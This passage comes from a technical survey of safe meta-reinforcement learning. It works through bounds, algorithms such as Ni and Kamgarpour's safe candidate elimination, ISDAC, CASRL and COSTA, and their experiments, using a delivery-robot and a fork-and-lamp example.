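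When tasks were less similar, the method reached high reward and low violations in Frozen Lake faster than the other starting policies. In Acrobot it reached zero violations, while the policy trained on another task earned high reward but did not meet both cost limits. In Half-Cheetah no other starting policy met the limit within 10 updates. When tasks were more similar, the policy trained on another task was competitive in all three environments, and Follow the Average Leader was competitive in Frozen Lake and Acrobot. On the Humanoid tasks labelled less similar, the policy trained on another task met the limit but did not learn to walk forward well.

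These results show that a carefully chosen starting point matters most when tasks differ, which is also where the bound is weakest. Khattar and colleagues do not test the predicted scaling, since they neither report $\hat D^*$ for any environment nor compare violations across a range of its values. The two Humanoid families have the same printed range, so they cannot be used to compare levels of similarity. The results appear only as plots, which makes the size of the differences hard to judge.

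### What the averages leave out

The theorems apply to finite sets of states and softmax policies stored as tables, whereas Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid have continuous states. Xu and colleagues extended the single-task analysis of CRPO to two-layer neural networks. The approximation error in their bound shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. The similarity bounds have no such extension. These bounds also assume that the agent knows when a new task begins. Khattar and colleagues contrast this with a harder setting in which each episode may come from a different, unannounced task and learning can take exponentially many episodes in the worst case.

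The more serious limit for safety is that $\bar R_C$ counts only the policy that CRPO returns. Suppose the delivery robot starts on a wet floor with an expected cost of 11 and needs 30 of its 100 updates to bring the cost within the tolerance. The robot must run those 30 infeasible policies, but they add nothing to $\bar R_C$ because CRPO cannot return any of them.

The average also uses signed differences, so low costs on some tasks can offset violations on others. With a limit of 2, a returned policy that costs 1 on each of 19 floors and 20 on the twentieth gives $\bar R_C=-0.05$, which looks like compliance. The proof gives a somewhat stronger guarantee because it bounds the violation on each task by a nonnegative quantity and then averages those quantities. The same bound therefore holds if tasks under the limit count as zero, which makes the average in the example 0.9.

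Even then, the whole violation may fall on a single task. Xu and Zhu's theorem, by contrast, limits the violation on every task, but one unusual task can loosen that limit for all of them. Ni and Kamgarpour require feasibility on each test task and count the trials needed to get close to the best policy for that task.

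## How many trials on the new task does safe adaptation need?

To count the trials, Ni and Kamgarpour build on Policy Collection-Elimination (PCE), an algorithm for problems without costs. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced PCE in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* so that an agent with enough practice can choose a policy from a list instead of learning one. In the simulator, PCE samples many tasks and keeps a short list of policies, each with a predicted reward. With high probability, the list contains a near-optimal policy for the new task. On that task, the agent runs the policy with the highest predicted reward. If the average reward strays too far from the prediction, the agent drops that policy and tries the next one.

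An agent that learns from scratch has regret of order $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$ over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. PCE's regret is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal C K}$, where $\mathcal C$ is the number of tasks needed to cover almost all of the task distribution. So if a problem has a thousand states but only ten likely tasks, the agent is roughly choosing among ten options.

PCE can violate a cost limit in its first episode, because the policy with the highest predicted reward may be infeasible on the actual task. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm, presented at ICML 2026, therefore starts from a common safe policy and gradually introduces the listed policies.

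### Collecting candidates in the simulator

Meta-training begins with a large batch of sampled tasks. A task covers every task within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The algorithm keeps the task that covers the most others, then repeatedly keeps the one that covers the most remaining tasks, until at most a fraction $3\delta$ of the batch is uncovered. Here $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy and $\delta$ sets the accepted chance of failure. If the batch is too small to show that the kept tasks cover the whole distribution, the algorithm draws a new batch twice the size.

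For each kept task, a constrained learning method such as CPO then finds a near-optimal candidate policy, which may exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$. The algorithm also computes a single policy $\pi_s$ that is safe with margin $\xi$ on all the kept tasks. Xu and Zhu's worst-task rule is one way to compute it. For each kept task, the algorithm stores the expected reward and margin of both the candidate and $\pi_s$.

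The first batch has $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$ tasks, which is about 48 million for $\delta=0.001$. If ten tasks are enough to cover the distribution, the batch size then doubles three times, reaching about 380 million tasks.

### Trying a candidate on the new task

On the new task, the agent picks the candidate $\pi_l$ with the highest predicted reward and runs a mixture policy

$$\pi_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s+\alpha\,\pi_l .$$

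At the start of each episode, the agent picks the candidate policy with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise, then follows that policy to the end. The mixture's expected reward and cost are therefore weighted averages of those of the two policies. $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the agent runs only the safe policy at first.

After every episode, the agent compares the average reward and average cost with the values predicted for the mixture. It drops the candidate if either average is off by more than

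$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n(1-\gamma)^2}}+\varepsilon(L+1),$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes since the last change and $L$ is the same factor as in the bound on how much a margin can shrink between similar tasks. The root allows for chance and the other term for errors from training. (The printed algorithm leaves the discount factor out of the recorded sums, but the comparison needs it because the predictions are discounted.) A candidate that survives long enough gets a larger share, and the averages start afresh.

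Suppose the delivery robot's floor is either wet ($\mu=0.25$) or dry ($\mu=1$). The best policy on a wet floor drives at 1 m/s for 18 seconds and at 4 m/s for two, which covers 26 metres at a cost of 2. The best policy on a dry floor uses full thrust and covers 20 metres. The robot therefore considers the wet-floor candidate first, whatever floor it is on. It tests this candidate by driving with the safe thrust of 0.25, which should cover 20 metres if the floor is wet. If the floor is dry, the robot covers only 5 metres and drops the candidate without running its policy. It then considers the dry-floor candidate, whose prediction of 5 metres for the safe thrust is correct.

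The proof relies on the agent trying the candidates in order of predicted reward, highest first. With high probability, the agent never drops the candidate that belongs to the new task, so the one it is trying always has a predicted reward at least as high as that candidate's. Either the predictions fail and the agent moves on, or the mixture's reward matches the prediction and the candidate is good enough even if it came from a different task.

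When the agent drops a candidate, it also discards the episodes it has collected, including those that ran only the safe policy. The safe-policy episodes would be just as useful for judging the next candidate, so reusing them could save many trials.

### How fast the candidate's share can grow

The agent raises the share only after

$$n\ge\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2 v^2}$$

episodes, where $v$ is the predicted margin of the current mixture. The chance error is then at most $v/4$. Since this error can enter twice, once between prediction and average and once between average and truth, the true margin is at least about half the predicted one. With $v_s$ for the predicted margin of $\pi_s$, the first positive share is

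$$\alpha_1=\frac{v_s-2\varepsilon(L+2)}{v_s-2\varepsilon(L+2)+2/(1-\gamma)} .$$

At this share, the mixture stays feasible even if the safe policy has only half its predicted margin and the candidate incurs the highest possible cost at every step. Later increases can be less cautious, because the mixture's measured cost also limits how bad the candidate can be:

$$\alpha_{m+1}=\frac{3v_s\,\alpha_m}{(2+\alpha_m)v_s+(4L+9)\varepsilon}.$$

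The theorem requires $\varepsilon\le\xi/(8L+18)$. For $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 190, so the accuracy $\varepsilon$ must be at most the margin $\xi$ divided by 1,538. With a margin of 1 and the largest allowed $\varepsilon$ (about 0.00065), $2\varepsilon(L+2)$ is 0.25 and $\alpha_1$ is $0.75/20.75$, or about 3.6 percent. The agent therefore runs the candidate in about one episode in 28. These episodes can far exceed the cost limit, because the limit applies only to the mixture's expected cost.

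The share cannot exceed $1-(4L+9)\varepsilon/v_s$, which is 50 percent in this example. The gap to that ceiling closes at a rate set by a factor that Ni and Kamgarpour call $C_l$. Their main text gives it as $\frac23+\frac{4L+9}{3v_s}$, which is 257 here. With that value, the second share would collapse from 3.6 to about 0.015 percent. The appendix has the correct formula,

$$C_l=\frac23+\frac{(4L+9)\,\varepsilon}{3v_s},$$

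which follows from the rule for $\alpha_{m+1}$ and gives 5/6. The second share is then 4.3 percent and the fifteenth 25 percent.

These percentages amount to long waits. With $K$ set to 10 million episodes and $\delta=0.001$, the agent runs the safe policy alone for about 78,000 episodes before the first mixture. At 20 seconds per episode, that is 18 days of continuous driving. If the candidate's cost is exactly at the limit, the mixture's margin shrinks as the candidate's share $\alpha$ grows, and each wait lengthens in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)^2$. It takes about 1.5 million episodes to reach a share of 25 percent.

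Dropping a poor candidate takes fewer episodes. About 1,400 are enough if the safe policy's reward differs from the prediction by 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. All these numbers come from worst-case bounds on chance error, and a robot whose episodes barely vary could need far fewer.

### Safety and regret

Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem assumes a common safe policy with margin $\xi$ on every task, which a given family may not have. If the accuracy condition also holds, every policy that the agent runs on the new task is feasible with probability at least

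$$1-26\delta-9\delta\ln\mathcal C_\varepsilon .$$

For $\delta=0.05$ this expression is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For $\delta=0.001$ and a covering number $\mathcal C_\varepsilon$ of 10, the expression is about 95 percent. The remaining 5 percent includes the possibility that the new task is unlike any kept task, in which case even the first episode of the safe policy has no guarantee. The theorem also does not cover tasks from outside the training distribution.

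With the same probability, the regret over $K$ episodes satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal C_\varepsilon K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi}+\frac{\varepsilon K}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\xi}.$$

The first term grows more slowly than $K$, so its contribution per episode vanishes over time. The second term's contribution remains because training accuracy limits the quality of the candidates and their stored predictions. According to the proof, the predicted reward of the candidate in use may fall short of the best feasible reward by up to $4\varepsilon L\big(1+\frac{1}{\xi(1-\gamma)}\big)$. In the example with margin 1, this bound is 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so training that is accurate enough for safety can still produce a poor policy. Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires $\varepsilon$ of about 0.000012, which is 54 times smaller. At that accuracy, the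 share can also rise to 99 percent.

The same analysis shows how much safe exploration adds to the regret bound. In an appendix, Ni and Kamgarpour remove the safe policy and run each candidate at full strength, as PCE does, but check cost as well as reward. The first term of the regret bound falls to $\sqrt{\mathcal C_\varepsilon K}/(1-\gamma)$, ten times smaller for $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 1. The agent starts faster but can violate the cost limit on the real task, and its summed violations have a bound of the same order.

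### The covering number

The covering number $\mathcal C_\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of tasks whose neighbourhoods of radius $\varepsilon$ together cover at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the task distribution. The list of candidates has at most $2\,\mathcal C_\varepsilon\ln(1/\delta)$ entries, so there are few policies to try when the covering number is small.

The number of tasks needed to cover nearly all cases is small when there are only a few tasks, or when a few of them account for nearly all the probability. For example, if the most common task has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, the ten most common tasks cover 99.9 percent of cases. Ye and colleagues prove that whenever task probabilities fall off exponentially, the number of tasks needed to cover all but a fraction $\delta$ of cases grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. Their counterexample is a set of $M$ equally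 likely tasks, each with a different best action. The agent has to test the actions one by one, however much it has trained beforehand.

For continuous families, the number of varying parameters matters most. If a single parameter is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the covering number is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}/\varepsilon$. For $k$ parameters spread evenly over a region, the covering number grows as $\varepsilon^{-k}$. For example, if each parameter is uniform between 0 and 1 and the distance between two tasks is the largest difference in their parameters, then at $\varepsilon=1/1{,}538$ one parameter requires about 770 tasks and three require about 450 million.

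The covering number can even be infinite. For the delivery robot, any two different friction values are at distance 1, so no finite list of floors covers a continuous range of friction. Random wheel slip would remove the problem, because the robot would then often end up in the same place on two similar floors. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the covering number is finite for families in which a small change in the parameters always means a small distance between tasks.

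### Upper and lower bounds on samples

The regret bound determines how much experience the agent needs before its policy is within a target gap $\Delta$ of the best feasible one. The final policy is an average of all the policies the agent ran, so it is feasible whenever they all were. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent needs the following numbers of time steps.

| Method | Time steps on the new task |
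|---|---|
| Ni and Kamgarpour, after meta-training | $\xi^{-2}\Delta^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-5}\;\mathcal C$, with radius $\xi\Delta(1-\gamma)^3$ |
| DOPE+, no training phase | $\xi^{-2}\Delta^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-6}\;\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert$ |
| LB-SGD, no training phase | $\Delta^{-6}(1-\gamma)^{-22}$ |

Both methods without a training phase explore safely from a given safe policy. DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the dynamics and solves a linear program for each new policy. LB-SGD, an earlier method by Ni and Kamgarpour, follows estimated gradients. Its bound does not depend on the number of states, but at $\gamma=0.9$ the bound's last factor alone is $10^{22}$.

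Meta-training therefore improves the bound when the covering number $\mathcal C$ is below $|S|^2|A|/(1-\gamma)$. This threshold is about 96,000 in Ni and Kamgarpour's 7 × 7 grid, which has 49 cells and four actions. Covering the grid's noise levels, which range from 0 to 0.5, takes about $0.19/r$ tasks for a radius $r$. One step in an unsafe cell costs 10 and the cost limit is 1.5, so the margin is at most about 0.15 on the theorem's scale, where a step costs at most 1. For a target gap of 1 percent of the maximum reward, the radius is 0.000015 and the covering number is about 12,500, roughly an eighth of the threshold. For a gap of 0.1 percent, the covering number is about 125,000, which is above the threshold, so meta-training no longer improves the bound.

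Ye and colleagues found a similar limit for problems without costs. They constructed a family of tasks in which knowing the task distribution exactly reduces an agent's regret by at most a factor of 16 once the number of episodes is large enough. The information from practice is fixed, but the agent needs more precision as episodes accumulate, so most of the benefit comes early.

Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound with the same formula as their upper bound. The proof uses a family of equally likely tasks in which a tree of passages leads to as many gates as there are tasks. Behind each gate, one action returns the agent to the same state with a certain probability, and each task except a reference one changes that probability slightly at a single gate. An agent has to examine every gate to find the change. The environment has about six states per task, so the covering number in this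 family is large only because the environment is large too.

The lower bound also applies to agents that may violate the limit while they learn and can sample any state and action directly, as long as their final policy must be feasible and close to optimal. In the worst case, then, staying feasible in every trial takes no more episodes than being feasible only at the end, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The large number of episodes comes from requiring strict feasibility. If the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, the version that runs candidates at full strength needs fewer episodes by a factor of about $1/(\xi(1-\gamma))^2$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of $\xi=1$.

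The lower bound describes a worst case, so it does not rule out faster adaptation in easier families. An agent whose safe policy reveals the task within a few episodes, as the delivery robot's does, does not need to go through the list. Ni and Kamgarpour cite two studies without cost constraints, by Chen and colleagues and by Mutti and Tamar, that prove better rates when tasks are clearly separated or easy to identify. They leave extending such results to constrained problems for future work.

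### The grid experiment

The grid was a favourable test. The tasks' noise levels came from a normal distribution with mean 0.3, truncated to the range from 0 to 0.5. Its second parameter is 0.03, which the paper's notation elsewhere suggests is the variance. In that case, the tasks are spread over most of the range. If 0.03 is instead the standard deviation, about 95 percent of the tasks have noise levels between 0.24 and 0.36, and the covering number is much smaller.

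Because the model was known and had few states, Ni and Kamgarpour could compute each candidate exactly by linear programming and measure the distance between tasks by comparing noise levels. The safe policy was optimal for the noisiest task, and optimal policies often use up the entire cost limit. If this one did, it had no margin on that task, although the theorem requires a positive margin on every task in the family. The same route along the edge would have left some margin on the less noisy tasks that the experiment mostly sampled.

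Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm had about half the regret of the best of three baselines: Xu and Zhu's method, DOPE+ and LB-SGD. DOPE+ and LB-SGD also received the safe policy from training, so the algorithm's advantage over them comes from its list of candidates.

These results test the theorem's constants only if the algorithm used the waits that the theorem prescribes. A margin of 0.15 instead of 1 makes the first wait more than 40 times as long, so the agent would run the safe policy for over 3 million episodes before trying its first mixture.

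## How can an agent stay safe before it knows which task it faces?

Ni and Kamgarpour's agent waits so long because it evaluates each candidate policy by averages over whole episodes. The delivery robot needs only one gentle push to learn its floor's friction. If it drives at the common safe thrust of 0.25 for the first second and then, on a floor with $\mu=1$, switches to full thrust, it covers 19.25 metres in 20 seconds without exceeding 1 m/s, almost as far as a robot that knew the friction in advance.

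Full thrust is safe here only because the robot has already measured the friction, so its policy has to depend on what it has learned as well as on its position.

### The belief as part of the state

Bayes-adaptive methods treat the agent's knowledge as part of its situation. Li and colleagues call the pair $(s_t,b_t)$ the information state, where $s_t$ is the physical state and $b_t(i)$ is the probability, given the context so far, that the agent faces task $i$. After each action $a_t$ the agent receives an observation $o_{t+1}$, made up of the reward, the next physical state and a safety measurement $h$ that is negative when that state is unsafe. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

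$$b_{t+1}(i)=\frac{O_i(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,b_t(i)}{\sum_j O_j(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,b_t(j)}.$$

$O_i$ is the probability of the observation if the task is $i$. Tasks that make the observation likely gain probability, tasks that make it unlikely lose it, and the denominator rescales the total to 1. For planning, the agent can forget the rest of its history, because some policy that uses only the information state is optimal. (A sequence model, like the one in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, reads the history directly instead.)

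The fork from the earlier example shows why safety depends on the belief. The hazard is on the left in some tasks and on the right in others, and the agent cannot stop. Now give it a lamp that it can switch on just before the fork. Using the lamp is safe, takes one time step and shows where the hazard is. The probabilities of hitting the hazard are:

| Belief that the hazard is on the left | Turn right at once | Turn left at once | Lamp first, then turn away |
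|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The agent is in the same place in both rows, but turning right is nine times as dangerous in the lower one. Labeling the place itself "safe" or "unsafe" can't capture this difference. Without the lamp, the agent's lowest possible chance of a crash is 10 percent at either belief.

A faulty lamp is less useful. Suppose it shows the correct side 80 percent of the time and the agent's belief that the hazard is on the left is 0.9. A reading of "right" lowers that belief to about 0.69, so the agent should still turn right. A single reading therefore never changes its action, and the risk stays at 10 percent. With two readings, the agent turns left only if both show the hazard on the right, and the risk falls to 7.2 percent. At a belief of 0.5, one reading cuts the risk from 50 to 20 percent.

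These probabilities assume that the agent's initial belief is right. If the agent starts out 90 percent sure that the hazard is on the left, but it is there in only half the tasks, turning right at once leads to a crash half the time. Reading the perfect lamp first still reduces the risk to zero, and reading the faulty one twice reduces it to 20 percent.

Defining safety through a belief predates safe meta-reinforcement learning. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, called an exploration policy safe if the agent could stop exploring at a random time and still return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. One of their counter-examples has two equally likely worlds, each with a different route back. Leaving the start is unsafe because the agent knows that a route back exists but not which one to take.

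Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that an agent cannot simply average the possible worlds into one model. For example, a gate might always open in one of two equally likely worlds and never open in the other. In the averaged model, the gate opens on half of all tries, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. They proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists under a given belief is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. Their algorithm uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which makes it stricter than necessary. It could explore grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

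### The probability of never violating

Li and colleagues define the safety value $Q_h^\pi(s,b,a)$ as the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. The optimal value $V_h(s,b)$ is the highest probability that any policy can reach. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow:

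$$V_h(s,b)=\max_a\;g(s,b)\sum_o O(o\mid s,b,a)\,V_h(s',b').$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, $O(o\mid s,b,a)$ is the probability of observation $o$ averaged over the belief, and $s'$ and $b'$ are the physical state and belief after that observation. The agent always knows $g$ for its current state because its observations include the safety measurement.

At the fork, if the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the hazard is on the left, turning right has a safety value of $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$. The lamp shows the hazard on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1. In either case the agent then knows which way to turn, so using the lamp has a value of $0.9\times1+0.1\times1=1$. An action's value therefore includes the benefit of the information it yields, without a separate exploration bonus, because the right-hand side of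 the equation uses the updated belief $b'$.

The equation is hard to use for learning, since it can have several solutions. A function that is zero everywhere satisfies it, for example, and an algorithm that started from zero would never leave it. Li and colleagues therefore introduce a discount factor for safety, $\gamma_h$, between 0 and 1:

$$V_{h,\gamma_h}(s,b)=\max_a\;g(s,b)\Big[(1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h\sum_o O(o\mid s,b,a)\,V_{h,\gamma_h}(s',b')\Big].$$

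They prove that this version has exactly one solution and that each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma_h$. The discounted value is the probability of reaching the end without a violation if the episode ended at random with probability $1-\gamma_h$ after each step. For any fixed policy, it approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1.

Discounting helps in noisy environments. If even the most careful policy has a 0.1 percent chance of a violation at each step, its undiscounted value, the probability of staying safe forever, is zero, the same as a reckless policy's. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the careful policy's discounted value is about 0.91.

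However, the discounted value overstates safety when the danger is distant. It is a weighted average of the probabilities of being safe up to each step, which never increase with time, so for any policy it is at least as high as the probability of never violating a constraint. An agent that is certain to hit something at step 100 has a true safety value of zero, but its discounted value is about 0.63 with $\gamma_h=0.99$ and 0.994 with $\gamma_h=0.95$. With $\gamma_h=0.95$, a rule that accepts any action with a value of at least 0.99 would let the agent continue.

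### ISDAC: a safety critic, a safety actor and an override

Computing exact beliefs and values is intractable for a simulated robot with continuous states, so Li and colleagues' practical algorithm, Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC), uses neural networks instead. An encoder like the one in PEARL turns the context into a Gaussian distribution over a hidden task variable $\xi$. Two actor-critic pairs then take $\xi$ and the physical state as input. In each pair, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates their consequences. The task actor and critic are trained to maximize reward, while the safety actor and critic are trained only to avoid unsafe states.

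On a new task, the agent repeats these steps with all network weights fixed:

1. It draws a value of $\xi$ from the encoder's distribution for the current context.
2. The task actor proposes an action.
3. If the safety critic's estimate for that action is below $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small constant, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead.
4. The agent adds the result to the context, which changes the encoder's distribution.

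The override also serves as a safety filter during meta-training, while the task actor learns to propose actions that pass the check. The actor's objective combines expected reward, a bonus for varied actions and $\lambda$ times the safety value. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the safety value is below $1-\delta$ and falls when it is above. The safety critic has two networks, and the agent uses the lower of their estimates to offset some of the optimism.

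The encoder learns from the errors of both critics, so $\xi$ must contain the information that helps predict reward or safety. It trains on a smaller, more recent set of data than the critics do because, as Rakelly and colleagues explained for PEARL, meta-learning works best when the data used for adaptation are similar in training and testing, whereas critics can learn from old data.

The override does not guarantee safety, because the agent takes the safety actor's action even when that action is also below the threshold. This is sensible when every action is risky.

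### Where the algorithm departs from the theory

The proofs assume that the agent knows the probability of every observation on every task and updates its belief exactly. The encoder does not have these probabilities, and its training does not ensure that its distribution over tasks is correct. ISDAC also uses $\xi$ differently from the theory.

The critics and actors receive a single draw of $\xi$, not the distribution it came from. At the fork, suppose each draw amounts to a definite guess about the side of the hazard, with 90 percent of draws on the left. The agent acts on its guess, so it turns right 90 percent of the time and left otherwise. It hits the hazard with probability $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$, almost double the 0.1 risk of always turning right. The safety critic does not detect this risk because it evaluates each turn under the same guess that led to it.

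The safety critic's training target has a related gap. The Bellman equation uses the updated belief $b'$ after the action, but the target that ISDAC uses is

$$(1-\gamma_h)\,g+\gamma_h\,g\,Q_h(s',a',\xi),$$

with the same $\xi$ before and after the step. The lamp changes nothing except what the agent knows, so this target gives it no credit. VariBAD passes the whole distribution to the policy, and a safety critic built that way, with the distribution updated inside the target, would be closer to the theory.

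This matters most when the safe course is to investigate first. When ordinary driving reveals the task within a few steps, as on the delivery robot's floors, the draws soon agree and the agent doesn't need to seek information.

### The Half-Cheetah experiments

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two families of Half-Cheetah tasks. The first has two tasks, running forward and running backward. Reward grows with speed in the required direction, and the speed must stay at or below 6.0. The second has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, each with its own target speed between 0 and 3, and a speed limit of 1.5, so about half of the targets are above the limit. A robot with a target of 3 can run no faster than 1.5 within the limit, so it loses at least 1.5 in reward at every step.

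The experiments compared ISDAC with PEARL, which has no safety mechanism, and with PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a learned penalty to keep expected total cost within a limit. The results are plots of reward and unsafe time steps per episode, averaged over three random seeds. PEARL earned high reward but had severe violations. PEARL-Lagrangian had fewer violations, though still well above zero. ISDAC kept violations near zero and earned competitive reward. It performed about as well as PEARL at low target speeds, but gave up reward at high ones to stay within the limit.

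These results support the state-wise approach, but Li and colleagues do not give the cost limit they set for PEARL-Lagrangian, and a positive limit would permit some violations. They also left out the gradient-based safe methods, which did not perform satisfactorily within their interaction budget. The experiments do not separate the effect of the override from that of the constrained training.

These experiments are weak evidence for reasoning about safety through beliefs. Within each family, every task has the same dynamics and speed limit, and only the reward changes. Whether an action is safe therefore doesn't depend on the task, and a safety critic could learn all it needed without $\xi$. Testing the theory's central claim would require tasks that differ in whether the same action in the same state is safe.

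### CASRL: planning with inferred dynamics

*Context-aware Safe Reinforcement Learning For Non-stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a framework called *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CASRL) for tasks whose dynamics change at the start of each episode. The agent has to infer the dynamics while it acts, but the sets of safe states and safe actions are known in advance.

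CASRL has no policy network. It learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. The predicted next state is the sum of two parts:

$$s'=s'_h+s'_g,\qquad s'_h\sim h(\cdot\mid s,a),\qquad s'_g\sim g(\cdot\mid s,a,C).$$

The prior model $h$ comes from a simulator without disturbances and does not use the context $C$, the transitions seen so far in the episode. The disturbance model $g$ uses $C$ to predict the remaining error in $h$. It is an attentive neural process, a network that accepts any number of observations and returns a distribution over possible functions, so its predictions can become more certain as data come in. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the KL divergence between what the network infers from a few transitions and what it infers from a larger set.

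At every time step, the agent samples many action sequences and simulates each one repeatedly, so that uncertainty in its model produces a spread of outcomes. It subtracts a penalty when the predicted probability of an unsafe state exceeds a tolerance. The penalty is at least the largest possible reward per step times the planning horizon, so no gain in reward can offset a violation. The agent ranks the sequences by conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

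The learned model may be inaccurate at first, so CASRL also runs each plan through the prior model alone and applies the same penalty if that simulation is unsafe. This prior safety constraint protects only against dangers that the prior model can predict. If the delivery robot's prior model had $\mu=0.6$, the constraint would allow a thrust of 0.5, which is double the safe value on the slipperiest floor.

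Chen and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so a plan is penalized if even one of its simulations is unsafe. A plan that avoids the penalty can still be risky. With 20 simulations per plan, for example, a 5 percent chance of a violation would go unnoticed 36 percent of the time.

The plans are also fixed sequences of actions, so at the fork the agent can consider "lamp, then left" and "lamp, then right", but not "lamp, then away from the hazard". With each sequence, the agent hits the hazard in some simulations, so switching on the lamp looks no safer than turning at once. If the agent did switch on the lamp, it would use the information when it planned again.

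Chen and colleagues tested CASRL on two simulated problems, with ten random seeds each. In the cart-pole problem, a cart on a rail has to swing a pole upright while keeping its angle between −10° and 225°. In the other, an arm with seven controls delivers medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, who moves forward and turns his head. The prior model came from simulations with one fixed setting, without safety constraints. The safe phase then drew new dynamics for each episode:

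| Problem | What varies | Pre-training | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length | 0.6 m | 0.2–1.0 m |
| | Pole mass and cart mass, each | 0.6 kg | 0.2–1.0 kg |
| Feeding robot | Patient's forward speed (printed in °/s) | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| | Head rotation about three axes | 0 | −2 to 2 °/s |

The agent planned 20 steps ahead, which is one second in the cart-pole problem and two seconds in the feeding problem. The baselines were PCPO, a constrained method for a single task; PETS, which plans with a learned model but ignores the context; and a version of MAML that updates a dynamics model by gradient steps. In Chen and colleagues' plots and heatmaps, CASRL had higher reward and a lower share of unsafe time steps than MAML, especially in the feeding problem. PETS did better than the others early on and then stopped improving. Removing the prior safety constraint raised the violation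 rate significantly, and the constraint reduced reward only slightly.

In the cart-pole problem, most of the violations that remained after training occurred when the pole and cart parameters were all near the ends of their ranges, furthest from the prior model's setting. In the feeding problem, they occurred mainly when the patient moved forward quickly. Violations in this problem also jumped early in training, because the arm had to learn to reach the patient before it could touch him.

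Unsafe transitions were rare in the data, so Chen and colleagues always included any unsafe transitions in a training batch among those the model had to predict. This lowered the prediction error in unsafe states without changing it in safe states.

CASRL starts each episode with an empty context, even if the last hundred episodes had similar dynamics. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models how the context changes from one episode to the next, so that the agent can derive constraints for conditions it has not met yet. If a robot's floor is usually wet the day after a wet day, such a forecast would give the robot a better starting belief than an empty context.

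### COSTA: inferring the task from recorded data

CASRL collects its data by acting in the changing environment. Where no simulator exists and exploration is dangerous, the agent may have to learn from logged data how to infer the task. COSTA, which Guan and colleagues developed for this setting, addresses two problems with using logged data.

Suppose the delivery robot's logs come from policies trained to stay near the speed limit. The logs show a thrust of 0.25 on the most slippery floor and 1 on the roughest, always at a speed of 1 m/s. An encoder could learn to tell the floors apart by thrust alone. If the robot then cautiously tried a thrust of 0.25 on a new rough floor, the encoder would misclassify the floor as slippery. The encoder has learned to recognise the policy that recorded the data instead of the task, which is a form of MDP ambiguity.

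COSTA uses contrastive learning to train an encoder that gives similar outputs for data from the same task and different outputs for data from different tasks. The encoder separates tasks by their safety constraints in particular. According to Guan and colleagues' published code, training starts with a generative model and a cost model for each task, followed by the encoder and then the policy, which takes the encoder's output as input. *MESA* instead adapts the safety critic to the new task.

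The other problem is that once the agent starts to act, its experience on a new task may contain combinations of transitions and rewards that appear in no log, and these make an encoder trained only on logs unreliable. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (2023) describes this problem in a setting without costs and proposes IDAQ, which measures how uncertain the encoder's data are, updates the belief only with experience that resembles the logs, and tries out guesses about the task. Because a wrong guess can break a constraint, COSTA relies on its safe exploration policy instead and filters the resulting trajectories with a Safe In-Distribution Score, which takes both reward and cost into account.

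On a rough floor, a thrust of 0.25 gives the delivery robot a speed of 0.25 m/s, which appears in neither log. This trial is the safest available and identifies the floor exactly, but a filter that keeps only familiar experience could discard it. The same filter could also discard evidence that a task is unlike any in training.

Guan and colleagues collected their data with constrained policy optimization on simulated MuJoCo robots, using three training tasks per environment, except in CheetahWalk, which had two. They compared COSTA with several methods, including FOCAL and CORRO, two offline encoders that *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts among the main steps in the field. FOCAL trains its encoder to keep tasks apart by a distance measure, and CORRO uses contrastive learning on single transitions. Guan and colleagues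 report that COSTA consistently balanced reward and safety and outperformed the baselines. They also tested unseen tasks in CheetahVel, where the robot must match a target speed. Two or three training tasks are few for learning how tasks vary, so the results are better evidence about telling known tasks apart than about adapting to new ones.

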